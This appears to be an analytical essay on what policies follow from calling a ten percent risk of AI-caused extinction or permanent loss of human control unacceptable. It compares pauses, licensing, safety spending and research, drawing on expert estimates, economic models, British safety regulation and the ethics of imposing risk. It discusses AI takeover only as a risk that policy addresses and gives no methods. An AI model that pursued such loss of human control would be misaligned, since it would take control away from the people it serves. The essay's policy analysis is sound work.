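# What policies follow from judging a ten percent risk of AI catastrophe unacceptable

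## The ten percent argument and the four policies drawn from it

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at every kind of mental work. Some of the researchers and company heads involved believe that such systems could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. Their estimates of this risk vary widely, but many are around ten percent. People commonly respond that nobody should accept such odds, and they usually go on to demand that governments stop the work or license it, or that someone spend more on safety, or at least on research. Even people who agree that the risk is ten percent and that this is intolerable demand different policies.

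Catastrophe here means human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, except where a source uses the word differently. The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if AI development continues under current laws, company practices and competition. Restraint means any policy that slows, limits or stops the development of more capable AI.

### The argument in print

A plain version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues begin with the thesis of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like present techniques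 would lead to human extinction. They then acknowledge that experts differ and that many put the chance at around ten percent, a figure taken from published collections of expert opinion. They ask how governments should respond if the chance were "only" that high.

Scher and colleagues begin their answer with the sentence "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." They then list responses that others have proposed. Governments could tightly regulate and license AI development. They could equip defenders early, or pool the work in one global project so that nobody has to race. One country could race ahead while slowing its opponents. Or the world could prevent the creation of superintelligence until humanity is ready. Scher and colleagues call prevention "the only acceptable solution" and propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to achieve it.

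MIRI's own researchers think the risk is much higher than ten percent. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The ten percent figure is a concession to less worried readers, but it weakens the case for a halt. If a halt would cut the risk in half, it would remove forty-five percentage points from a ninety percent risk but only five from a ten percent risk. The downsides of a halt are also at least as large in the ten percent case, and probably larger, because the benefits it postpones are more likely to materialize if AI usually turns out well. A reader who accepts only the ten percent figure therefore cannot simply adopt MIRI's conclusion.

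Besides giving the ten percent figure, Scher and colleagues compare a halt with racing towards superintelligence, which is the right kind of argument. They concede that a halt would forgo useful AI, create some openings for authoritarian power, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and cost industry and investors money, but they judge racing to be worse. Their argument depends heavily on the claim that developers are not on track to solve alignment (getting an AI system to reliably pursue what people want) in time, which they say they "will not fully defend" in the paper. They also doubt licensing, because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. But a regulator that cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one could still refuse every application, so ignorance about alignment does not by itself favour a halt over strict licensing.

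### September 2026

The argument reached a mass audience in the second week of September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, resigned in a series of posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). He also wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, 2026). His first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo (*I Agree With Jacob*, 2026).

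The companies had not responded publicly to earlier resignations of this sort. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the risk at over ten percent within the next decade. He said that the company was doing what it could but still had no plan for aligning a superintelligent system. Hubinger named no policy in the posts that Stanciuc quotes. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

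Others outside the company agreed. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that ten percent seemed a not unreasonable estimate, that one percent would be silly, and that nobody knew how to produce a sound figure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 carried his remarks in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) and attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon, although Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published by Axios, attributed part of the shock to different readings of the number. Inside a lab, ten percent can be shorthand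 for enormous uncertainty, while the public takes it literally, as they would the odds of a crash on a plane they were about to board.

Much of the criticism was about the number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that most people take an alignment lead's percentage for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed extinction by 2030 and said that constant talk of it had made AI's real harms worse. Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions* that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called such predictions "hurtful". Huang had Hinton especially in mind, and complained that Hinton's figure was based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied in October, in an interview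 that 凤凰网 reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), that he was not making a prediction but trying to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. That is a fair defence of saying ten percent in public, but it also means that the figure cannot decide between two policies when the choice is close.

People can favour restraint without relying on the ten percent estimate. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, thinks that AI will not exterminate humanity but that fear of extinction may strengthen a movement against what the technology companies are already doing.

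The week produced much less on remedies. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had failed to answer the essential question of what anyone was supposed to do. That was slightly unfair, since Coxon's sixth post had suggested "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published a day earlier, he called for slower progress but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

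paddo concludes from this that the two men never disagreed about the danger, only about who gets to hold the wheel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of that suspicion: Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when its chief executive offered to help set the pace. The suspicion may be right. But two honest people could also agree that AI might kill everyone and differ over whether a ban would make that less likely.

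### Four policies

Most of the demands that people attach to the ten percent are versions of four policies.

- A pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI, for a set time or until some condition holds. It can be worldwide, as in MIRI's proposal, or the decision of one company. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause in which a single leading lab stops its frontier training runs on its own definition, moves staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if the others do not follow.
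- Licensing is a rule that a developer may not train or deploy certain systems until an authority accepts evidence that they are safe enough.
- Safety investment is money, computing power and staff that go into lowering the risk while development continues.
- Research only means learning how large the risk is and what would reduce it, with no new limit on development. It is a natural position for someone who shares Gold's doubts about the number without dismissing the danger.

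These policies can be combined, and usually are. Scher and colleagues would ban the largest training runs and have an authority approve and monitor mid-sized ones. Their plan combines a pause with licensing, and its purpose is to give alignment research time. Amodei wrote in September that he had become convinced that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow the rate at which models improve, though he stops short of a pause. The combinations matter because each policy affects how useful the others are. A pause without safety work mostly postpones the danger, and safety work may come too late if capabilities keep improving at full speed.

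### From the number to a policy

With a pause as the conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. If AI development continues on current terms, the probability of catastrophe is about ten percent.
2. A ten percent probability of catastrophe is unacceptable.
3. Therefore governments should impose a pause.

The argument's premises concern only one course of action, continuing as now, so they support a pause no more than they support licensing or a doubling of safety budgets. Choosing a policy means comparing at least two courses of action, and every alternative has its own probability of catastrophe. Similarly, a patient who knows that a disease carries a ten percent chance of death does not yet know how risky the operation is.

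A version that reaches its conclusion has to be longer:

1. If AI development continues on current terms, the probability of catastrophe is about ten percent, and that is unacceptable.
2. Under a pause that governments could actually adopt and keep, the probability would be lower by some amount.
3. That reduction is worth more than the pause costs, together with any new risks it creates.
4. No other available policy, or combination of policies, does better.
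5. Therefore governments should impose a pause.

The added premises amount to a test that applies to any policy. Call the baseline risk minus the risk under a given policy its risk reduction, in percentage points. A policy is justified on balance if the value of its risk reduction exceeds its costs plus any new risks it creates. In symbols, with *p*₀ for the baseline risk, *p*₁ for the risk under the policy, *V* for the value of avoiding catastrophe, *C* for the costs and *N* for the new risks, the condition is

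(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *V* > *C* + *N*.

If a pause in one country lets a more reckless developer elsewhere take the lead, the added risk of catastrophe belongs in *p*₁. *N* should include only other harms, such as a police state that grows out of enforcement but stops short of catastrophe, so that the same risk isn't counted twice. If several policies pass, the best is the one for which the left side exceeds the right by the most.

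The same ten percent baseline risk can favor different policies, depending on how much each one changes the risk and what drawbacks it has. As an invented example, suppose each policy's drawbacks, including any new risks, are measured by how many percentage points of catastrophe risk one would accept to avoid them. If a pause lowers the risk to six percent and has drawbacks worth three points, it is one point better than carrying on. If licensing lowers the risk to seven percent and has drawbacks worth one point, it is two points better than carrying on, so licensing is the better policy. If the pause instead lowers the risk to four percent, it is three points better than carrying on and therefore better than licensing. But if reckless developers take the lead during the pause and the risk rises to eleven percent, the pause is worse than carrying on even if it has no other drawbacks.

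Even if "unacceptable" means a limit that should not be weighed against costs, anyone who applies that limit still has to find out which policies, if any, would bring the risk below it.

Amodei comes close to the same point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He concludes that the question is how to build AI as well as whether to build it. The risk does depend on such choices, and MIRI can also appeal to this, since declining to build superintelligence for now is a choice that changes the odds.

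### Similar estimates, different policies

The gap shows up in people's positions. Hinton's most detailed recent statement on policy is an interview of 6 October, summarised by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He had just attended a closed briefing for US senators and liked an idea he heard there: developers should have to prove an advanced system safe before release, as drug companies do with new medicines. He also thinks that AI development will not stop and should not simply stop. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton joined 400 scientists later that month in calling for a global body to contain AI. Amodei's figure is dated September 2025 in a collection of such statements by the campaign group ControlAI.

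| Who | Estimate | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, for MIRI | Around 10 percent for extinction, granted for the sake of argument; MIRI's own view is far higher | A worldwide halt until developers can build superintelligence safely |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20 percent for extinction within the next few decades (凤凰网, October 2026) | Proof of safety before release, as for new drugs (虎嗅网), and a global containment body (Constantin) |
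| Dario Amodei | 25 percent that things go "really, really badly" (ControlAI, September 2025) | Slower development, with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits in law; no pause (Amodei, November 2026) |

The estimates cover slightly different events. Amodei's "really, really badly" is looser than extinction, and he attached no date to it. Still, it would be hard to explain the positions in the right-hand column by the estimates in the middle one. Among those who gave their own figure, Amodei gave the highest, yet he rejects a pause outright as "both infeasible and undesirable". Elon Musk told a senator in March 2025 that annihilation was "20% likely, maybe 10%", within five to ten years. He still runs an AI company, having indicated that the race would happen without him, and he responded favourably when Amodei proposed pacing.

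Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, responds on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

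Lifland does not list the size of the baseline risk among the disagreements. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and he does not expect a year or two of work to show with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two, if developers used it for alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk" that something goes seriously wrong. Both could be right, because cutting the risk from ten percent to three would reduce it greatly without making it very small.

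## What it means to call a risk unacceptable

People who call a risk "unacceptable" can mean different things, which support different policies. In the comparative meaning, a better option is available. In the threshold meaning, the risk is above a limit, and no benefit can make up for that. In the prohibition meaning, nobody may impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Whether cutting the risk from ten percent to three would be enough depends on which meaning is intended.

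### A better option

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued that people accept options, not risks. Someone who drives to work accepts driving as a whole, including the chance of a crash, because the alternatives seem worse. If a fast, safe train opens, the same chance of a crash may become unacceptable even though the road is no more dangerous. In an article also called *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) opposed judging a risk apart from the technology's benefits or without considering the views of everyone exposed to it.

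In the comparative sense, a person who calls a ten percent risk unacceptable claims that some other option is better. That option could be any of the four policies.

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asked how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. He summarised the answers in a talk, *A.I. & Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025). The highest acceptable risk is 33 percent if utility is logarithmic, 2 percent or less if people are more averse to risk, and about 25 percent if AI also halves the death rate. Whether a ten percent risk is acceptable therefore depends on which of these assumptions hold.

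The working paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares never using the technology with using it at once. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10 percent a year, but there is a one-time probability *δ* that everyone dies immediately. If *U*₀ is the value of the future without AI, and *U*₁ its value with AI when nothing goes wrong, using AI is worthwhile as long as (1 − *δ*) × *U*₁ is greater than *U*₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

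*δ*\* = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁.

How far *U*₁ exceeds *U*₀ depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With what economists call a risk aversion of 2 or 3, well-being approaches a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already close to it. Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, roughly the American figure. At a risk aversion of 2, his formula gives the future a value of 325 units without AI and 341.7 with it, so the cut-off is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. The cut-off is 1.9 percent at a risk aversion of 3 and 35 percent close to the logarithmic case. Even if AI made consumption infinite overnight, the cut-off at a risk aversion of 2 would rise only to 7.1 percent.

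The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives. If AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to half a percent, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, the good future is worth 458 units and the cut-off rises to 29 percent. At a risk aversion of 3, the cut-off is 26.5 percent. Someone who expects AI to double the human lifespan should therefore accept a ten percent risk if the only alternative is never to build it, but someone who expects mainly more goods should refuse.

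The 33 percent figure comes from a simpler model, in which AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of use. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk is one in three. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the best choice is not to start. Jones calls both rates "completely made up", and few people who put the risk at ten percent would claim to know it to within a factor of two.

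The model has other limits. Jones treats a ten percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of ten percent of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree and want lower cut-offs. A commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objected that he leaves out the true arguments against extinction and so overvalues options that risk it. The most important omission for choosing a policy is the option to delay. Jones notes in his conclusion that it may be best to wait until the risk can be lowered, but his cut-offs compare only proceeding now with never proceeding.

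Jones's formula can be extended to include waiting. In the case where a ten percent risk looks well worth running, with a risk aversion of 2 and a halved death rate, using AI at once is worth 412 units (90 percent of 458) and never using it is worth 325. Waiting ten years, with no risk from AI in the meantime, is better still if it lowers the risk to 5 percent or less. So a person can accept Jones's most permissive assumptions about longer lives and still find a ten percent risk unacceptable in the comparative sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a more detailed model of the choice between waiting and using AI at once.

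### A limit that benefits cannot buy off

If utility is logarithmic and AI makes consumption infinite at once, Jones's cut-off is 100 percent. Any gamble short of certain extinction would then be worth taking, a result Jones himself finds unappealing. Cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on risk, which is one reason safety regulators add their own.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The bottom region contains risks that people regard as trivial in daily life, up to about a one in a million chance of death per year. The middle region contains risks that people tolerate for some benefit, as long as whoever creates them keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. The top region contains unacceptable risks. HSE would rule out an activity in this region "whatever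 the level of benefits", unless someone can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it.

For workers, HSE's unacceptable region begins at a one in 1,000 chance of death per year. For members of the public, who bear the risk for the benefit of society at large, it begins at one in 10,000. HSE also considers an accident that kills 50 people or more at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year.

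Ten percent over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1 percent a year, which is a hundred times the limit for the public. Some catastrophes, as defined here, would leave people alive under a permanent loss of control, but even if only half of all catastrophes killed everyone, the risk of death would be fifty times the limit. An added 1 percent yearly risk of death would roughly double the average Briton's chance of dying in a given year, which was 1 in 97 in 1999. For a girl between 5 and 14, it would multiply that chance by about ninety. Staying within the limit for a decade would mean a total risk of about 0.1 percent, so cutting the risk from ten percent to three would still leave it at thirty times the limit.

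HSE describes its limits as guidelines and says that they "rarely bite", since most British industries do far better. Public concern often matters more. For example, Britain began to license commercial providers of adventure activities after four young people died canoeing in 1993, although the historical risk was low. Most of HSE's statistics also come from accident records, which do not exist for AI. Even so, the risk would meet the limit only if the ten percent estimate were a hundred times too high.

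If "unacceptable" means above a limit, a developer who got under the limit would still have to invest in safety, because the remaining risk would have to be as low as reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v. The National Coal Board* (1949), a British court said this means weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. Whoever creates the risk may stop reducing it only when the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. In 2001, HSE valued a one in 100,000 reduction in one person's risk of death at about £10. At the same rate, a reduction of one percentage point is worth £10,000 for each person exposed, and the gross disproportion test can require spending more than that.

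When such a regulator calls a risk unacceptable, it usually forbids the activity only until the risk is reduced. British potters once used glazes containing raw lead, which poisoned many of their workers. Manufacturers developed glazes that contained less lead or released less of it, the law eventually required them, and lead poisoning in potteries is now rare. For AI, the corresponding policy is licensing, or a pause that ends when a developer can show that a system's risk is below the limit.

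Some hazards are banned outright because nobody can be confident of controlling them. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, for this reason in 1967. MIRI's researchers in effect put superintelligence built with present methods in the same class, while Amodei, who believes that AI can be built safely, sees it more as a hazard that can be controlled. Both could use HSE's limits and still disagree about whether a safe design is possible. HSE is also stricter about new developments, because refusing permission for one costs much less than altering an existing one. It advises against most new housing near chemical plants where the risk of death exceeds ten in a million per year, a tenth of the usual limit for the public. A similar rule for AI would favour stopping a system before training over withdrawing it once millions of people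 depend on it.

If no available control brings an activity within the limits, HSE considers a ban. A ban works when the regulator has authority over everyone who creates the risk. But suppose developers elsewhere would carry on, so that a pause in one country would lower the risk of catastrophe only to six percent, and licensing only to seven. Both figures are far above the limit, so the limit gives no reason to choose one over the other. The sensible choice is then the option with the better balance of risk and cost, while the search continues for one that meets the limit. That choice relies on the comparative meaning of "unacceptable" again. HSE makes some allowance for such cases. Emergency services may run an intolerable risk for a short time to save lives, and where a hazard is already widespread, as with asbestos, somebody has to deal with what is already there even after a ban.

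Some people would set the limit for extinction risk at zero. The essay *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that a society that keeps accepting such risks will almost certainly die out, and that a society willing to set the limit later will keep postponing it, so it has to set the limit now. Repeated risks do make extinction almost certain if they stay the same size. After seven gambles at ten percent each, the chance of survival is below one half. But if the first gamble carries a ten percent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving any number of them is at least about 81 percent. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a successful AI project might make the world safe enough to end the series. The essay itself makes exceptions for AI that reduces other extinction risks by more than it adds, and for cases where the alternative is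 worse than extinction. Both exceptions require comparing the risk from AI with the alternative, so even this limit is not quite zero.

### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed

A company could compare its options carefully, stay under every limit and still be gambling with other people's lives. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) begins with a man who plays Russian roulette on someone asleep. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out, so nobody is harmed. Most people would still say he had violated the sleeper's rights. No amount of enjoyment could justify what he did, a bystander would have been justified in using force to stop him, and a court could punish him. With a six-chamber revolver the risk is about 17 percent, not much more than the ten percent in the argument about AI.

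Philosophers have struggled to say which risks such a right covers. If it covers every risk, making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, because a toaster can start a fire. If it covers only high risks, it does not forbid a man to pick a revolver at random from a large collection in which only one is loaded, point it at a sleeper and pull the trigger. He may not do this, even if the collection is so large that he imposes less risk than the toaster does. Smith takes another case from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a polluter can dump a chemical in a pond shared with one neighbour, who then has a one in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river with a million people downstream, who each have a one in a million chance. If the right applied only above some level between the two, the polluter should choose the river, although the chance that somebody is harmed there is about 64 percent.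 The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* adds that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive such a level.

These puzzles don't help a developer defend a ten percent risk of catastrophe, because that risk is high for each person and falls on everyone. They matter more for deciding when a developer who has stopped may start again, since a right against every risk, however small, would rule out even a system far safer than a car.

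The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has a more workable version. In slides hosted by KTH in Stockholm, he rejects weighing total risks against total benefits and holds that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that stands unless something overrides it. A fair system of risk-taking can override it if the system works to the advantage of each person exposed. Road traffic comes close to such a system, since most people who face its dangers also use the roads. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019), in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, apply his approach to health care and emphasize whether people accept a risk, whether they can influence it, and how fairly the advantages and risks are shared.

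AI development on current terms does badly by these standards. A few companies decide how much risk to run, and most of the people exposed cannot vote in the countries where those companies work. Hansson's conditions could in principle be met, for instance by an international body that answered to the public and spread the benefits widely. They therefore support a halt until such an authority exists, but not necessarily a permanent ban. A vote would not fully settle the matter, because the losing side would still be exposed to the risk. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people, and so more reason to accept risk for it. One group's consent is therefore weak evidence of what another would accept.

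Jones remarks in his talk that each person dies from cancer or from AI, and that only the total risk matters. Someone who believes in a right against risk would reject that, because the people who pause AI do not kill the patients who die of cancer in the meantime. A delayed cure is a great loss, but nobody has imposed a risk on those patients. On this view, the halved death rate that raises Jones's cut-off above 25 percent counts for much less.

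Suppose one of four leading companies stops, the other three carry on, and the total risk stays at ten percent. Under the comparative meaning, the company had no reason to stop, counting only its effect on the risk. Under the prohibition meaning, it had to stop anyway, because the rule concerns what each company does to other people, whatever the total risk. Smith cites Robert Nozick, who held that nobody may infringe a right even to reduce the number of infringements overall, though he left open an exception for averting "catastrophic moral horror".

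Companies usually answer that others will build the technology anyway. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers the same excuse from a company that mistreats emulated human minds because its competitors would, and finds it self-fulfilling, since companies create the race they say they fear if they all act on the excuse, and the race slows down if none of them do. The analogy with AI developers is fair, though the paper concedes that the ethics of technological races are difficult and that its point may not be decisive. The point is also weaker against a single company than against the companies as a group, because one company cannot make the others stop by stopping itself. A company that takes the prohibition seriously should therefore also press for rules that bind its competitors.

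A company has a better defence if its presence lowers the total risk, say from eleven percent to ten, because it is more careful than the competitors it holds back. McCarthy allows that one may infringe a right for a strong enough reason, as when someone who suddenly falls ill takes a drug from another person's stockpile to save their own life. Lowering everyone's risk of death by a percentage point might well be such a reason. But the company profits from believing it has this effect, so the people exposed to the risk should want someone better placed than the company to judge whether it does.

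### The aeroplane, the operation and the asteroid

Campaigners often compare developing AI to boarding an unsafe plane. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* describes an imaginary test flight of a new plane that its engineers think has a 14 percent chance of crashing. Almost nobody would board. Staying on the ground is a better option, and the risk is far above any limit a regulator would set for passengers. The risk is unacceptable in the sense of being prohibited only if somebody forces people on board, since a test pilot who knows the odds may fly. AI is worse than the plane in this respect, because nobody can opt out of the risk. But the comparison makes refusal look too easy. A passenger who stays home runs no risk of crashing, whereas a country that stops developing AI may still face AI built elsewhere, as well as diseases that AI might have cured. And when a plane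 is unsafe, regulators ground that design until someone fixes it, without banning flight.

A patient who will otherwise die within the year should usually accept an operation with a ten percent chance of killing them. That risk is a thousand times HSE's yearly limit for the public, but the limit applies to risks imposed by others, and this patient has agreed. Supporters of fast AI development compare humanity to the patient, since almost everyone alive will die of something that better medicine might prevent. The comparison fits the old better than the young. In Britain in 1999, the yearly risk of death was 1 in 36 for men aged 65 to 74 and 1 in 8,696 for girls aged 5 to 14. A surgeon may not operate on a whole town because some of its people are ill. A patient whose illness progresses slowly might also wait a few years for a safer technique.

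Suppose finally that astronomers find an asteroid with a ten percent chance of hitting the Earth in ten years and killing everyone. Nobody is imposing that risk, so calling it unacceptable cannot mean that someone's activity should be prohibited or limited. People would still call it unacceptable, meaning that humanity should track the asteroid more closely and pay for a way to deflect it. The comparison supports research and safety investment, but it is a poor one for countries where companies are building advanced AI, because those countries can tell the companies to stop. It is closer for countries with no such companies.

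### Precaution and its own risks

A deflection mission could also go wrong and turn a near miss into a hit. People often cite the precautionary principle as a reason to act against AI without waiting for proof, but its main difficulty is that remedies can create dangers of their own. The philosopher Neil Manson, in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), found that the many versions of the principle share a three-part structure. A damage condition specifies how bad the possible harm must be, a knowledge condition how strong the evidence must be, and a remedy what to do when both hold.

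An AI catastrophe would be severe enough to meet any damage condition. Whether the evidence is good enough is more debatable, since nobody can observe how often AI causes extinction, but it would be strange to wait for proof. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that it would be neither rational nor morally defensible to ignore every early sign of danger that falls short of full scientific proof. If he had checked a revolver and concluded that it was empty, he might say he knows it is unloaded, but he would reasonably object if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger. Similarly, when the likelihood of a harm is very uncertain, HSE assumes that the harm will occur and bases its decision on credible scenarios of the consequences.

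Specifying the damage and the evidence for it does not determine the remedy. The same damage and evidence could be paired with a research programme, a licensing scheme or a worldwide ban, and each pairing is a different precautionary principle.

Manson's main objection is to principles that forbid an action merely because it could cause a catastrophe. More capable AI could kill everyone, but so could a pause, for example by starting a war over its enforcement or by leaving the world without a vaccine that AI would have designed in time. Such a principle therefore forbids both continuing AI development and pausing it. Regulators face a milder form of this problem, and HSE gives the example of a ban on one solvent that leads people to use a more hazardous one.

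Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He borrows from John Rawls three conditions under which it is reasonable to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the options they reject must have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner also counts only realistic outcomes. This answers much of Manson's objection, because a far-fetched story about a pause no longer cancels out a serious worry about AI.

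AI probably meets the condition about probabilities, but the more firmly someone who argues from ten percent trusts that figure, the less they can rely on Gardiner's principle. They can still use the principle if they treat the figure as Hinton does, as a way of conveying a real but unmeasured chance. The condition about gains is harder to meet. On Jones's figures for a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption would justify only a small risk, so people might reasonably care little about getting richer. But many of them would care a great deal about living twice as long, and so would anyone with a fatal illness.

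The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable outcome. If one company or country pauses alone, others may realistically still cause a catastrophe, so the worst outcome is the same as without the pause. Maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, then gives no reason to prefer pausing. A reliably enforced worldwide halt could have a better worst outcome, unless enforcing it could realistically lead to a catastrophic war.

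## What the ten percent is conditional on

Anyone who claims that a policy lowers the risk needs a figure for the risk without the policy. Ten percent may or may not be that figure, because people use it for at least four different quantities:

- The baseline risk, as before, assumes that AI development continues on current terms.
- The overall risk is the probability of catastrophe all things considered. A forecaster who gives it has already allowed for the laws, treaties and safety work they expect.
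- The risk given superintelligence is the probability of catastrophe if somebody builds it.
- The risk within a period covers only catastrophes before a certain date. Any of the other three can come with such a deadline.

An argument for a new policy must compare the baseline risk with the risk under that policy, over the same period and for the same kind of catastrophe. The kind matters because humanity could permanently lose control and still survive in material comfort, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out. A figure for extinction alone should therefore be lower than one that also covers loss of control.

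Quoting only the risk of catastrophe given superintelligence can hide the benefit of a ban on building it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if they do, and no other way for catastrophe to come about. The risk for the century is then ten percent. A ban that halves the chance of building superintelligence cuts the risk for the century to five percent but leaves the risk given superintelligence at 20 percent.

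An estimate of risk depends on the period it covers. A ten-year worldwide pause would cut the risk within ten years almost to zero, even if the same catastrophe then happened in year twelve, so a fair comparison has to run well past the end of the pause. Two estimates of ten percent can also describe very different risks if they cover different periods. A constant risk of ten percent per decade would add up to about 65 percent over a century.

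### What the published estimates measure

Much of the evidence that experts put the risk at around ten percent comes from one series of surveys. In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, most of whom answered only some of the questions. An earlier version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), contains the exact wording. One group estimated how likely it was that further progress in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. Two other groups answered variants of this question, and nearly everyone answered a broader one about the long-run effects of AI.

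| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome from future AI advances "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, on the assumption that AI able to outperform humans at all tasks will exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

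Only one of the four medians is ten percent. None of the questions specified what governments would do, so each researcher had to guess. The most natural reading is that they gave the overall risk, but some may have assumed that nothing would change, and the answers don't show who did. Scher and colleagues' "around a 10% chance" refers to future AI advances in general, but they also cite the 38 percent of researchers who gave at least a ten percent chance of an extremely bad outcome in response to a question that assumed the AI would exist.

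A survey at Harvard came closer to asking about the baseline risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used the general question but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 percent, and the median fell between 40 and 60 percent. The added word may have raised the answers, but people who attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most researchers, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. The survey can't separate these causes.

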